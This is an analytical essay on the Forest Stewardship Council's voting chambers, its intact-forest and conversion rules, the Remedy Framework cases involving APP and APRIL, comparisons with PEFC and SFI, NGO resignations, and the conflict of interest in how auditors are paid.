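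The pilots produced draft indicators, which FSC proposes to use. But FSC concluded in its annual report for 2025 that the approach could not be scaled up, because national groups might have had to repeat the whole process for several landscapes in each country. At the 2025 Assembly, members rejected Motion 48, which proposed a voluntary framework for working at landscape level.

### Motion 45 removes the thresholds

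By then, members had decided to drop fixed thresholds. Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at Utrecht University, proposed Motion 45. He is an individual member of the northern environmental sub-chamber, so his vote carried very little weight. Richard Donovan from the economic chamber and Ernesto Rafael Marval Muñoz from the social chamber seconded the motion, and WWF and ATIBT supported it.

Zwerts spent much of the six months before the vote discussing the text with Indigenous peoples, trade unions, governments and WWF, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*. He kept lobbying at the Assembly and amended the motion two days before the meeting ended. ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025) reports an "overwhelming majority" in favour but gives no vote shares. Industry could not have passed the motion without environmental votes.

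The motion replaces fixed thresholds "with immediate effect" by management that maintains or restores a forest's ecological integrity and its social and cultural values. FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025), the full text, sets out what companies and FSC must do in return:

- Areas that were intact on 1 January 2017 keep a special status, with stricter management and monitoring than comparable areas.
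- Indigenous and traditional peoples assess whether the maps classify their forests correctly.
- Companies monitor wildlife and habitats under the canopy, for example with camera traps and sound recorders, and compare logged areas with unlogged ones before and after logging.
- Managers change their methods if the results are poor, and auditors issue non-conformities for flawed monitoring.

This could reveal damage that satellite maps miss. A forest can look intact from above after hunters have killed most of its large animals, and the motion cites an estimate that more than half of all intact landscapes have lost significant biodiversity under the canopy. But it is also harder to audit than a percentage. An auditor can measure 80% on a map, but it takes research to find out whether elephants are declining because of a logging road, poachers or a dry year, and a company may have finished logging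 before anyone knows the answer.

The timing favours companies as well. Motion 65 had a fallback that increased protection if the drafters were late. Motion 45 removes the threshold first and leaves FSC and the national groups to write the monitoring rules afterwards. FSC would presumably still have to change the national standards that contain a threshold. The general duty to maintain high conservation values remains, and the Principles and Criteria still list intact landscapes among them. Davies notes that any logging that compromises a forest's intactness would arguably breach that duty, which might give NGOs grounds for a complaint.

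### A loss or a repair?

NGOs and other members disagreed about this well before the vote. Davies describes a larger group that thought the thresholds drove forests out of certification, and a smaller one that thought FSC had repeatedly weakened them for commercial reasons. Some environmental members told him that FSC had never implemented Motion 65 as intended. They see Motion 45 as abandoning a promise that FSC never properly tried to keep. WWF supported Motion 45, which suggests it saw the change more as a repair.

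Zwerts argues that keeping FSC companies out of a forest that the government has already assigned to loggers does not save it, because an uncertified company or illegal loggers will log it instead. His research in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo found that certified forests had more large mammals, such as gorillas and elephants, than uncertified ones. ATIBT adds that some operators in the Congo Basin had to abandon certification because of the thresholds.

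This is good evidence that FSC logging is better than other logging, but much weaker evidence on whether it is better than no logging, which the 80% rule was supposed to achieve inside the protected core. The International Union for Conservation of Nature considers industrial logging inappropriate in intact primary forests and has warned that even well-managed logging causes significant damage there.

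So the answer depends on what would otherwise happen to a particular forest. In the Republic of the Congo, where almost every certified hectare was at risk, a looser rule with serious monitoring may well protect more than a strict one. In Canada, where the consultants foresaw no job losses for ten years, companies might have been able to tolerate a strict threshold, although ATIBT says the rule was untenable there too. A stakeholder in Australia told Davies that the existing approach worked well. Motion 45 nevertheless drops fixed thresholds everywhere.

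The timber company Interholco credits the motion with resolving a "long-standing stalemate" (*FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update Intact Forest Landscape conservation*, 2025), and Zwerts told ATIBT that it ended a "decade-long deadlock". Members passed motions on intact forest in 2014, 2017, 2022 and 2025, so this was not a deadlock in the sense used here. Most of the trouble arose in the years between the votes.

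### Conversion and the 1994 cut-off

The rules on conversion, the replacement of natural forest by plantations or another land use, developed differently. For years, FSC generally refused to certify plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. Under its Policy for Association, FSC can also cut ties with a company for activities it considers unacceptable, such as illegal logging or large-scale conversion, even outside certified forests. FSC cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper (APP) in 2007 and with APRIL, another large pulp producer in Indonesia, in 2013.

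The old cut-off was simple and strict, but it gave a company that had cleared forest in, say, 2000 little reason to repair the damage, because the plantation would remain ineligible. Motion 37, proposed by the board, moved the cut-off to 2020. It won 90% of the environmental vote in Bali on 13 October 2022, and large majorities in the other two chambers. Earthsight reports that many environmental groups were keener on it than companies were.

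Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the change. Its forest policy director, Gemma Tillack, called it a "massive risk to the reputation of the FSC system" because it could give APP and APRIL the label again. The network says the two companies have cleared more than 2 million hectares of Indonesian rainforest.

NGOs did not vote as one bloc. WWF's offices alone hold about 17% of the environmental chamber's vote, judging by the mid-2025 membership list. If they had all voted against the motion, support in the chamber could not have reached 90%, so most of them must have supported it or abstained. This vote doesn't fit the usual picture of NGOs defending forests against an economic chamber that wants weaker rules.

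Davies points out that FSC also held a lengthy consultation on conversion to build consensus, but never ran a similarly broad process for intact forest. That may explain why Motion 37 has not needed three rewrites.

### The Remedy Framework

In exchange for the later cut-off, companies must make up for the harm they caused between 1994 and 2020. Under the Remedy Framework, a company starts with a baseline assessment of the damage, negotiates with the people affected, and then restores forest or pays compensation, with independent checks. Companies that FSC has excluded can regain certification once their remedy has been verified, according to Holst in *We are hungry for rights, not years of waiting*.

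The potential gains are large. In *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*, Soeprihanto (2025), secretary-general of Indonesia's association of forest concession holders, writes that ecological recovery could reach 1 million hectares in the country. This is an industry estimate, but Kokok Yulianto of WWF Indonesia also sees remedy as perhaps the "last chance" to bring environmental and social interests together, and says at least 800,000 hectares of degraded forest need restoration.

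The two biggest cases both ran into trouble in 2025. FSC suspended APP's process in January, after it emerged that the Wijaya family, which owns APP's parent group Sinar Mas, also controls Paper Excellence, an FSC-certified company now called Domtar. A company owes remedy for its whole corporate group, so if FSC defines that group too narrowly, a family can keep the FSC label on one business while another escapes its obligations.

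FSC lifted the suspension after a forum in Jakarta in June 2025, where affected communities and others urged it to move faster. According to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper*, the legal review of the group's structure was still under way. FSC reasoned that APP would have to remedy past harm whatever the review found, and that more delay would put people's access to remedy at risk.

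APRIL's parent company, RGE, was the first to enter the process. In September 2025, FSC suspended its agreement with APRIL over an incident that an independent investigator had yet to examine. APRIL (2025) objected that FSC should have let it explain itself first, and warned that "remedy delayed is remedy denied". FSC had made much the same argument for resuming work with APP. The communities could fairly make this argument, but it is weaker coming from the company that owes them remedy.

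APRIL has since had a much bigger setback. On 19 November 2026, Indonesia's forestry ministry revoked its subsidiary RAPP's permit for 338,536 hectares in the Sumatran province of Riau. MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau* reports that a government task force cited recurring peatland fires, about 18,400 hectares of oil palm, unauthorised mining and damage to protected areas. RAPP said it was still studying the basis for the decision, according to Republika's *PT RAPP Telaah Keputusan Pemerintah Terkait PBPH Perusahaan* (2026).

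Choirul (2026) reports in *WALHI Desak Hutan Eks RAPP Dipulihkan, Bukan Dialihkan ke Korporasi Baru* that the Indonesian environmental NGO WALHI wants the government to restore the land and not hand it to new companies. The revocation could also complicate remedy, because APRIL can still compensate people for past harm but cannot easily restore land it no longer controls. FSC has no authority over the land's next holder unless that holder wants a certificate.

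### NGOs and communities on both sides of Motion 28

Motion 28 at the 2025 Assembly was an attempt to tighten the Remedy Framework. Tillack said it would make companies that had caused serious harm deliver real repairs before they could return to FSC. It applied only to corporate groups that FSC had excluded. Patrick Anderson of the Forest Peoples Programme, an NGO that works with affected communities in Indonesia, also supported it. He told Holst that assessments were happening before local people knew what the assessors were looking at, and that the motion would give communities training, information and the ability to negotiate.

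Mangarah Silalahi disagreed. He represents an Indonesian forum on community forestry that supports 12 villages in Sumatra and Kalimantan, where more than 5,000 people had signed petitions authorising him to speak for them. He counted nine new requirements in the motion and feared they would delay justice for people who had lost their forest 25 years earlier. Soeprihanto made a similar case for the concession holders, who also had a commercial interest in avoiding new requirements.

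Tillack replied that the latest amendments would let remedy continue while FSC strengthened the process. But members appear to have voted the motion down, based on FSC's lists of motions and results. Babatunde Olarewaju, a member from Africa, later complained to FSC Africa that an "aggressive and visible campaign" against the motion had shut down meaningful discussion. Without the chamber totals, outsiders cannot tell whether companies vetoed the motion or NGOs and community groups helped to defeat it.

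The defeated motion's supporters may still get part of what they wanted. At an Assembly session described in FSC's *Continuous learning for environmental and social healing*, Salem Jones, FSC's director of system integrity, said planned work would continue whatever happened to the motion. That work includes indicators for checking that communities have given free and informed consent, procedures for deciding which companies belong to a corporate group, and a digital platform to monitor results. Staff can therefore adopt some of a defeated motion's ideas, but members have less power to insist on them.

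### How much of a won vote survives

Motion 65 gave NGOs influence. Without it, FSC would almost certainly not have had an 80% rule in 2017, or 19 national standards with that threshold in 2025. Some companies gave up their certificates over the rule, so it must have changed what they could log. But the rule weakened within a few years, and after eleven years members voted to replace it.

Companies achieved this through their ability to leave FSC, not by outvoting NGOs. The biggest changes, in 2022 and 2025, needed a majority in the environmental chamber. A veto can stop members from repealing a rule, but it cannot keep companies in FSC, and by 2025 FSC faced losing almost all its certified forest in the Republic of the Congo. NGOs that defend a strict rule therefore have to consider whether any certified forest will be left for it to protect.

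It is harder to say how much of Motion 37 has survived. The new cut-off date is intact, and FSC's readiness to suspend APP and APRIL suggests it takes the conditions fairly seriously. But at the time of the Panama meeting, three years after the vote, the villages Silalahi represents were still waiting for results.

In both cases, relaxing a rule took much less work than delivering what companies owed in return. FSC can change a date or delete a percentage in a single document, but monitoring wildlife or compensating a village takes years and needs funding. The order of these steps therefore matters. Motion 37 requires excluded companies to complete verified remedy before they get the label back, which gives them a reason not to delay. Motion 45 would have been a safer bargain for NGOs if it had kept each country's threshold until the new monitoring rules were ready.

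## How FSC's rules compare with those of industry-led forest labels

Forest owners and timber companies have set up their own labels to compete with FSC. Comparing their rules with FSC's is the closest available test of what NGO votes change, but it can't isolate the effect of those votes because the labels differ in other ways too.

The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) approves national forest labels around the world. The largest by area is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which operates in the United States and Canada. According to PEFC (2026), the labels it approves covered 296 million hectares at the end of 2025. SFI alone covered 145 million, compared with FSC's 171.4 million.

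### Who votes in PEFC

Organisations of forest owners from twelve European countries founded PEFC in 1999, according to *Do you know how PEFC is governed?*, an article by IFCC, PEFC's Indonesian member. They thought FSC had designed its rules for tropical forests and large holdings. *Promoting Sustainable Forest*, a paper that argues the owners' case, adds that FSC could not at first certify owners as a group, so Finland alone would have needed 350,000 separate certificates. FSC now lets small owners share a certificate.

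PEFC sets benchmark requirements, and its national members develop labels that meet them. Each national member has one to seven votes, depending on the fees it pays, according to PEFC's *General Assembly* page. International stakeholder members, such as companies and trade associations, have one vote each. PEFC does not reserve a share of the vote for any interest.

PEFC's members had 142 votes in May 2024, according to the minutes of that month's assembly (PEFC, 2024). The 33 stakeholder members had 23% of the votes, and the national members had the rest. The national members include government agencies, such as the Guyana Forestry Commission, and business groups, such as the Federation of Thai Industries. IFCC describes the support of their country's forest owners as a distinctive feature of national members.

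PEFC had 33 stakeholder members at the end of 2025. All but two were companies or associations of forest owners and businesses, and the other two were an international federation of building and wood workers' unions and RECOFTC, a community forestry centre in Asia. None was an environmental NGO, although PEFC says it particularly wants environmental and social NGOs to join. APRIL and an APP company were members, even though FSC had cut ties with both groups.

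An NGO that joined PEFC would have about 0.7% of the vote, almost twice the weight of any single NGO's vote in FSC, but it would not belong to a chamber. If 40 NGOs joined, they would have 40 of 182 votes, or 22%, too few to block a decision even if it required a two-thirds majority. In FSC, as few as 47 environmental organisations could block any motion.

The pulp producer Suzano has about 0.7% of the vote in PEFC, and the eleven FSC members with its name together have about 0.9% in FSC. A large company can therefore have much the same weight in both bodies, but they differ in who holds the rest of the vote.

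PEFC says its decisions rest on consensus and that no single group can become too powerful (PEFC's *Our Board of Directors*). At its May 2024 assembly, nobody voted against any item, and no item had more than five abstentions. Most of the business was routine, but it included a new standard for certification bodies. FSC members rejected more than half of the motions they voted on in 2025. PEFC's members may disagree less than FSC's, or they may resolve their disagreements before the vote.

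Under PEFC's guide to nominations, a Nominations Committee is supposed to balance the board among interests that include conservation groups and trade unions (PEFC (2019)). However, PEFC asks its members to make the nominations. In 2024, the committee looked for someone from an African environmental NGO, found that members had nominated no suitable candidate, and widened the search to the whole southern hemisphere. Members elected an African director in December 2025, but she works for the paper company Sappi, where she leads environmental performance and certification programmes (PEFC (2025)).

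### SFI copies the three-way split

The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's main trade body, founded SFI in 1994 in response to FSC. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) describes how SFI separated from the association in stages. At first, companies reported on their own compliance. SFI added the option of independent audits in 1998 and became a separate non-profit in 2001, though the association still employed SFI's executive and some of its staff. SFI became fully independent in 2007.

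In 2002, SFI adopted a three-way division of interests like FSC's. Its board now has 18 seats, and SFI says the environmental, social and economic sectors have equal voting power. It lists six economic directors and five from each of the other two sectors, presumably because two seats are vacant. The social directors include a trade unionist and the head of a First Nations forestry council. The environmental directors include the heads of Ducks Unlimited Canada, the Arbor Day Foundation and the Society of American Foresters, a professional body.

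SFI includes NGOs too, and on paper it divides power much as FSC does. But SFI's board approves its standards, while FSC's members can propose and vote on motions themselves. SFI's environmental directors come from organisations that mostly plant trees, conserve land or represent foresters. None of these organisations is well known for organising boycotts of timber companies, unlike some of FSC's founders.

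### Whose written rules are stricter

Researchers have long disagreed about whether competition makes private rules stricter or laxer. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, had already taken up the question for forests. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things under the name of strictness. They separate three:

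- **Scope:** whether the rules address an issue at all.
- **Prescriptiveness:** whether they impose a specific, mandatory requirement.
- **Policy settings:** how demanding that requirement is.

For example, a rule requiring companies to have a policy on streams has scope but prescribes very little. A ban on logging within a fixed distance of a stream is prescriptive, and its setting is that distance.

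Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the scope and prescriptiveness of FSC's US standard and SFI's standard from 2008 to 2016. They coded both on 48 social and environmental issues taken from a report for the US Green Building Council. The two standards had similar scope, which hardly changed, although both began to cover carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC's standard did so by more, which widened the gap between them.

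They could not combine the settings into a single score because most can only be compared in words. This table gives some of their examples.

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Converting forest to other uses | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped for conservation, with some restoration | Support for conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore it |
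| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | A written policy to recognise and respect their rights |
| Public reporting and consultation | On public and private land | On public land |
| Worker safety | Posted guidelines, safety terms in contracts, and records | A written commitment to follow the law, and training |

The requirements that FSC added were also more likely to cost companies money. A ban on forest conversion, for instance, can stop a company from selling land for housing. Many of the requirements that SFI added, such as training, may even have benefited companies by improving their work and reputation.

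The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* calls FSC and SFI "very similar in many regards". This is easy to reconcile with the coding, because the two labels cover nearly the same subjects.

The coding may overstate FSC's increase. The new US standard contained many more requirements than the national template before it, but FSC's regional standards in the United States may already have imposed some of them on loggers. The comparison also leaves out audits and enforcement, and it ends in 2016. FSC United States' *US Forest Stewardship Standard* (2026) summarises a later version, so the gap may be different now.

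Kadam made a broader but cruder comparison by counting changes to the global FSC criteria and to SFI's equivalent, called performance measures. Between 2005 and 2015, FSC added 16 criteria and removed eight, while SFI added nine measures and removed four. These counts show how much each organisation rewrote its rules, but they are a poor measure of strictness, because a new criterion can be trivial and a one-word change can matter a great deal. Judge-Lord and colleagues provide much better evidence that FSC's rules were stricter, at least in the United States.

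### Whether the forests are better off

Strict rules are of little use if companies ignore them or would have behaved the same way without them. The broadest recent evidence comes from a study of forest cover in 70 countries from 2000 to 2021, by Inoussa Boubacar of the US Forest Service's products laboratory and Yaya Sissoko of Indiana University of Pennsylvania. According to FSC's summary in its 2025 report, the study found that certification helped to maintain or increase forest cover in every income group and climate zone, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries.

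This is encouraging, but it is hard to establish cause from national data. Companies may seek certificates more often in countries where governments already protect forests well. FSC also certifies only about 4% of the world's forest, so to visibly affect a typical country's total, certification would have to make a very large difference in certified forests or change practice well beyond them. And forest cover is an odd measure for a label whose main purpose is to improve logging, and even a plantation can count as forest.

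Kadam used a different outcome, the percentage of species under threat, in 91 countries from 2008 to 2019, and a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies with local conditions. FSC certification had a positive association with biodiversity where population density and tree loss were high, but only if people also perceived good control of corruption and the country extracted relatively little oil, coal and gas. The label may therefore work best in countries with reasonably competent governments. The analysis has the same basic weakness as the 70-country study, which is that certificates were not assigned to countries at random.

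Studies of particular forests can provide more direct evidence and a fairer comparison than national averages. Zwerts, for example, found more large mammals in certified forests in Central Africa, though companies that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with.

SFI also seems to do some good. Kadam studied its standard for mills that buy wood, using surveys of logging sites in the US state of Georgia from 2002 to 2019. Loggers followed recommended practices more often where the buying areas of more SFI-certified mills overlapped, and less often where those of more uncertified mills did. A rule that costs companies little can still help if it reaches many small landowners who would never apply for a certificate themselves.

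Graf conducted 69 interviews in Chile and found that FSC certification had fundamentally changed how forestry companies worked. This followed campaigns that linked local activists with buyers in the United States and Europe. But he argues that the companies later gained influence over FSC and pushed out its critics. His interviews cannot measure the effect on forests, but they help explain how the same written standard could achieve less over time.

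None of this evidence compares FSC forests with similar forests under PEFC or SFI. It gives some support to the view that certification helps, but very little to the view that FSC's stricter rules help more.

### How much of the gap the votes explain

FSC and SFI would probably have written different standards even if they had used identical voting rules from the beginning, because their founders had different aims. Many of FSC's founders wanted an alternative to boycotts, while the trade association that founded SFI wanted an alternative to FSC. FSC was also fairly strict before it had three chambers.

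FSC and the industry-led labels also attracted different companies. Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom studied the competition between the labels in the early 2000s. According to Kadam's summary of their work, many companies and landowners stayed away from FSC because its rules were complex and expensive to follow. A company that already logs carefully can meet a strict standard cheaply, so it has more reason to join FSC and less reason to vote against strict rules as a member. FSC's economic chamber may therefore be easier to persuade to accept strict rules than the industry as a whole.

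However, the voting system partly caused this sorting. Cashore, Auld and Newsom also found that companies and landowners did not expect FSC's governance to represent their interests fairly. If some chose SFI because NGOs could outvote them in FSC, the voting system affected both labels by changing who joined them. Removing the whole effect of different membership before estimating the effect of the voting system would then miss part of that effect.

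Comparing the labels can also understate FSC's effect if competition from FSC made its rivals stricter. SFI introduced independent audits and a three-way board after FSC had both. Kadam thinks FSC may have led rival systems to change their ecological requirements, though he notes that new international thinking about ecosystems could also have done so. Suppose FSC has binding requirements on 40 of the 48 issues and SFI on 25, but SFI would have had them on only 15 without a stricter competitor. The gap between the labels would be 15 issues, but it would have been 25 without that competition.

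Some critics accuse FSC of lowering its standards to attract companies. If they are right, this has also narrowed the gap between FSC's rules and those of industry-led labels, and NGOs have lost some of their influence to a competitor in which they had hardly any votes.

SFI's history is the best evidence that equal shares are not enough. By 2008 it had included three sectors for about six years, yet its rules did not catch up with FSC's over the next eight. An environmental seat seems to matter less than who fills it and whether that person's organisation wants costly rules. FSC's history also suggests this, since its US standard became more prescriptive even though business gained a larger share of its board after 2002.

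A national group, not the General Assembly, wrote that US standard, so global motions can explain only part of the result. NGOs probably still had a say through the group's own chambers.

The case for crediting NGO votes is strongest for rules whose history is known, such as Greenpeace's 80% threshold for intact forest. NGO votes also plausibly explain why FSC kept some costly global rules, because either NGO chamber can veto a motion to relax them, which NGOs cannot do in PEFC.

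It is safer to attribute the rest of the gap to NGOs' influence in general than to their votes. NGOs helped to found FSC, draft its rules and persuade retailers to ask for its label, and any of these could have made its standards stricter than SFI's. A better test of the votes' effect would follow national standards from first draft to final text in countries where both FSC and PEFC operate, and record which requirements companies tried to remove and who stopped them.

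## NGO departures and the limits of a vote

FSC members can also put pressure on one another by threatening to leave. When an environmental NGO resigns, FSC loses its endorsement, but the environmental chamber keeps its third of the vote, so the votes of the chamber's remaining members count for slightly more. When a company withdraws its forests from certification, FSC loses certified area and fees, but the company can remain a member and keep its vote.

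### A company that threatened to leave

In April 2025, the Swedish forest company SCA told FSC that it might suspend certification of its Swedish forests from 1 June. It would keep using PEFC there and remain an FSC member. SCA manages nearly a fifth of Sweden's FSC-certified forest, according to Book Chain Project's *FSC's response to SCA's decision on its forest management certification* (2025).

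SCA's main complaints concerned the Swedish standard. It thought the rule on Indigenous consent, which in Sweden protects Sámi reindeer herders, could turn joint planning into "a de facto veto". It also objected to a 1,000-hectare limit on land-use changes, such as building wind farms. And it felt outnumbered by other businesses, because forest owners made up no more than 5% of the economic chamber.

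FSC (2025) replied that SCA would miss the chance to influence the rules by leaving, and pointed to the coming revision of the Swedish standard and the General Assembly that October. In its press release *Swedish Forest Company SCA's Exit from FSC Certification* (2025), the conservation group WILD.org called the plan a direct attack on Indigenous rights.

SCA seems not to have carried out the threat. SCA (2025) announced in December that it would keep its certificate as long as it considered its talks with FSC and the Swedish Sámi association constructive. The company and the association were working on a joint strategy for reindeer husbandry. So the threat led to negotiations outside any ballot, but had not yet changed the standard. The Sámi association also had a reason to negotiate, since herders would lose the protection of FSC's consent rule on any land that SCA withdrew.

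Environmental members face a similar calculation when they vote on a strict rule. Suppose a lax rule protects 2 million hectares by setting aside 20% of 10 million certified hectares. A rule that sets aside 30% protects more only if more than about 6.7 million hectares stay certified (2 ÷ 0.3). If the owners of more than a third of the forest would leave, an environmental group could reasonably vote for the lax rule. This assumes that forest outside FSC gets no protection, which is too pessimistic in countries with good forestry laws. NGOs in those countries can ignore more of the owners' threats to leave.

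### What an NGO takes with it

When Greenpeace International left in 2018, FSC (2018) said the decision did not change the balance between the chambers. This was arithmetically correct. With the mid-2025 membership, one departure from the northern environmental sub-chamber would raise each remaining organisation's share of the total vote from 0.238% to 0.242%. If all 21 WWF members left, the smallest group of organisations that could block a motion would shrink from 47 to 41.

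But departures can change how a chamber votes. If an environmental chamber had 100 equal votes, with 55 members against relaxing a rule and 45 in favor, the resignation of 11 opponents would let the change pass by 45 votes to 44. The strictest NGOs are presumably the most likely to resign, so each protest resignation makes the next compromise easier to pass.

An NGO's threat to leave sways companies only if they expect its departure to damage the label. Suppose a paper maker earns €3 million a year from the label, and a proposed rule would cost it €1 million a year. If rejecting the rule would drive NGOs away and halve the label's value, the company would lose €1.5 million a year. It should vote for the rule if it thinks the chance of that loss is above two thirds (1 ÷ 1.5). A single NGO's departure is unlikely to halve the label's value while WWF still supports it.

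Greenpeace International further reduced its own leverage by continuing to encourage companies that needed virgin wood fibre to buy 100% FSC-certified material, with extra checks. This was consistent with its view that other labels were worse, but it gave buyers very little reason to stop using FSC.

### Who left and why

In 2008, several members warned FSC in a joint statement that its problems threatened their own credibility. According to Preferred by Nature (2011), they wanted better work from certification bodies, a better complaints process, and tighter rules on "controlled wood", the uncertified material that FSC allows in mixed products. Both NGOs and businesses signed the statement, including Greenpeace, the forest campaign group FERN, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation (SSNC), the timber company Precious Woods and an association of African forest industries.

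The three NGOs then made different choices. SSNC left FSC Sweden in 2010 over what it called greenwashing there, but continued to support the international organisation. Protect the Forest, another Swedish group, welcomed the move in *FSC resignation is welcomed in Sweden* (2010), which accused certified companies, including SCA, of logging old-growth forest without facing sanctions. Fifteen years later, SCA complained that the Swedish standard was too restrictive.

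FERN (2009) explained why it was still an FSC member and which FSC policies or actions would make it resign. FERN resigned in June 2011, citing insufficient progress on the 2008 requests and FSC's growing cooperation with carbon offset standards, which it considered irreconcilable with its own work.

The second reason was a disagreement about offset policy, which might have persisted even if the environmental chamber had held all the votes. FERN rejected offsets on principle, while some environmental groups see them as a way to pay for forest protection. The question is still open within FSC because the 2025 Assembly never voted on the motion about offset markets.

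Greenpeace stayed for another seven years. Its adviser Grant Rosoman told Preferred by Nature in 2011 that the group did not want to "walk away and fight from the outside", though he found it hard to lower his colleagues' expectations of FSC.

On 26 March 2018, Greenpeace International (2018) announced that it would not renew its FSC membership. Matt Daggett, who led its forest campaign, said Greenpeace was no longer confident that FSC alone could consistently guarantee enough protection, especially in countries with weak governance. He also called on certification schemes to publish maps of the areas their wood comes from. Five months earlier, the economic chamber had blocked compulsory public maps of certified forests. Daggett did not mention that vote, but it probably contributed to Greenpeace's decision.

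Greenpeace International and FSC also disagreed about FSC's purpose, which a different voting system would not have settled. Greenpeace called FSC a "tool for forestry and timber extraction", according to ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018). FSC denied that it allowed deforestation but accepted part of the description, replying that responsible forest management includes harvesting and that this was its core mandate.

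### Who stayed

Some of Greenpeace's national offices stayed in FSC. Greenpeace USA (2018) believed the label could help protect Indigenous rights and woodland caribou in North America, and its forest campaign director kept his seat on the board of FSC's US branch. Greenpeace Canada (2018) gave similar reasons and added that FSC's talks between different interests were critical to resolving disputes over logging in caribou habitat. Greenpeace Finland also stayed for the time being, as did WWF Finland, according to FSC Finland's *Environmental NGOs continue developing FSC certification of forest industry in Finland*.

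These decisions fit Greenpeace International's complaint about uneven application. Canadian and Congolese forests come under the same General Assembly, with the same chambers and vetoes. But in Canada, NGOs can also rely on functioning courts and an FSC branch with its own Indigenous chamber.

WWF has been FSC's most important NGO supporter. In 2020 it called FSC the only credible global forest certification system and praised its due diligence and mix of stakeholders, according to Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*. It also wanted stronger conflict-of-interest checks on board candidates, and had recently questioned one candidate itself. WWF had joined the international board that January, which gave it better access to decisions than most critics had, but also a stake in defending those decisions.

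Two years after Greenpeace International left, even Rosoman told Eco-Business that FSC was the best system of its kind. He and WWF largely agreed about how FSC compared with other labels, but disagreed about whether being the best was enough to justify an endorsement.

### The open letter of 2021

On 25 October 2021, as the General Assembly opened online, 33 NGOs sent FSC's board a letter that Earthsight had coordinated. The signatories included FERN, Rainforest Action Network, the Indonesian and Russian offices of Greenpeace, and ten Polish groups, several of them local. WWF did not sign. Some of the signatories belonged to FSC, and others never had.

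The letter, Earthsight's *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC* (2021), acknowledges that FSC has had beneficial effects in some regions. But it describes the environmental chamber's major supporters as increasingly "ignored or drowned out" by the timber industry. Its main demands were:

- an end to direct payments from companies to their auditors
- public maps of logging concessions and published summaries of more audits
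- compulsory tracing of every certified product to its source
- the FSC logo only on wood that is entirely from certified forests
- tougher action against companies linked to serious abuses, with a lower burden of proof

The NGOs objected that certification bodies, which vote in the economic chamber, help decide the rules they are paid to apply, but the NGOs did not ask for a larger share of the vote.

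The signatories had different hopes for FSC. In Earthsight's *NGOs urge ‘immediate’ reform at ethical wood label to fight global deforestation* (2021), Timer Manurung of the Indonesian group Auriga Nusantara said he expected the letter to improve FSC drastically. Yehor Hrynyk of the Ukrainian Nature Conservation Group thought the letter should be the last of its kind, and that environmentalists should forget FSC if FSC failed to react.

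FSC responded that it could not solve illegal logging and poor forest management alone. It encouraged critics to file complaints and said the best way to bring about change was to become a member, according to Mongabay's *NGOs say FSC label offers little protection for forests, indigenous people* (2021).

That advice was weaker than it sounds. A year later, the economic chamber narrowly blocked volume tracking, despite overwhelming support from the environmental chamber. More NGOs in the environmental chamber could not have changed the economic chamber's result, but they could have helped by finding business allies and drafting a text that companies would accept, which is roughly how a weaker version passed in 2025. FERN and Greenpeace International had also already been members for many years.

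### FSC's income and who pays the auditors

FSC depends financially on the companies it regulates. Certification bodies pay FSC an Annual Administration Fee (FSC 2023) and generally recover the money from their clients. Companies that promote labelled goods but have no certificate of their own pay for a trademark licence. In 2020, Eco-Business described audits as a major source of FSC's income.

Nearly 98% of FSC's certificates are chain-of-custody certificates, which are for companies that process or trade forest products. Their number grew by 6.6% in 2025, and FSC called its financial position healthy. The Asia-Pacific region has 57% of them. FSC is tightening its checks in China, which could cost it fees in its largest market. Weak enforcement could also cost it income if fraud made the label worthless, but that loss would come later and be harder to predict.

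Companies choose and pay the certifiers that audit them. Simon Counsell of the Rainforest Foundation, a founder member of FSC, regards this as a fatal flaw that he helped to build into the system. In WRM's *The rot at the core of the FSC apple*, he argues that certifiers compete by being lenient, because each certificate brings them years of income from later visits. If those visits are worth €20,000 a year for five years, a certifier that refuses a certificate gives up €100,000.

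Counsell also reports that some of the largest certifiers threatened to leave if FSC enforced its rules too strictly. FSC could not certify forests without enough auditors, so this gave a handful of firms a kind of veto outside the chamber voting system. Counsell is a committed opponent of FSC, and the certifiers might describe the same conversations differently.

The 2021 letter proposed escrow accounts, in which a third party holds the company's payment and passes it to the auditor. But escrow would do little if companies still chose their auditors, since a strict auditor could lose the next contract. Counsell went further, proposing that companies pay FSC, which would award each audit by competitive tender and have independent evaluators check a random sample. FSC would then have more control over quality, though its income would still depend on certificates.

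Tammy Coe of the Rainforest Alliance, an NGO that was then also a certification body (CB), defended the existing system. *Can CBs deliver independent audits?* (Coe, 2017) argues that rotating auditors and judging staff on quality, instead of on how many clients they keep, can protect their independence. Coe also warns that having an outside body assign the work could put small certifiers out of business, and she argues that auditors who know a company can work more efficiently. However, familiarity can also make an auditor less willing to fail a client.

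### Why Motion 61 did not settle it

Coe was responding to Motion 61/2017, on the integrity and credibility of certification assessments. The Rainforest Alliance could not support the motion's original wording, which she considered too prescriptive, but would accept a study of the problem. According to FSC, the motion passed with 83% of the vote overall, with 65% in the economic chamber and over 90% in each of the other chambers.

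According to Earthsight, the motion committed FSC to looking into threats to the system's integrity. FSC commissioned a report and presented it at the 2021 online meeting. The report acknowledged that the arrangement for paying auditors posed a threat, and recommended more research into how widespread the damage was. FSC cited the risks of higher costs and poor uptake, and the discussion ended without a decision on who should pay auditors.

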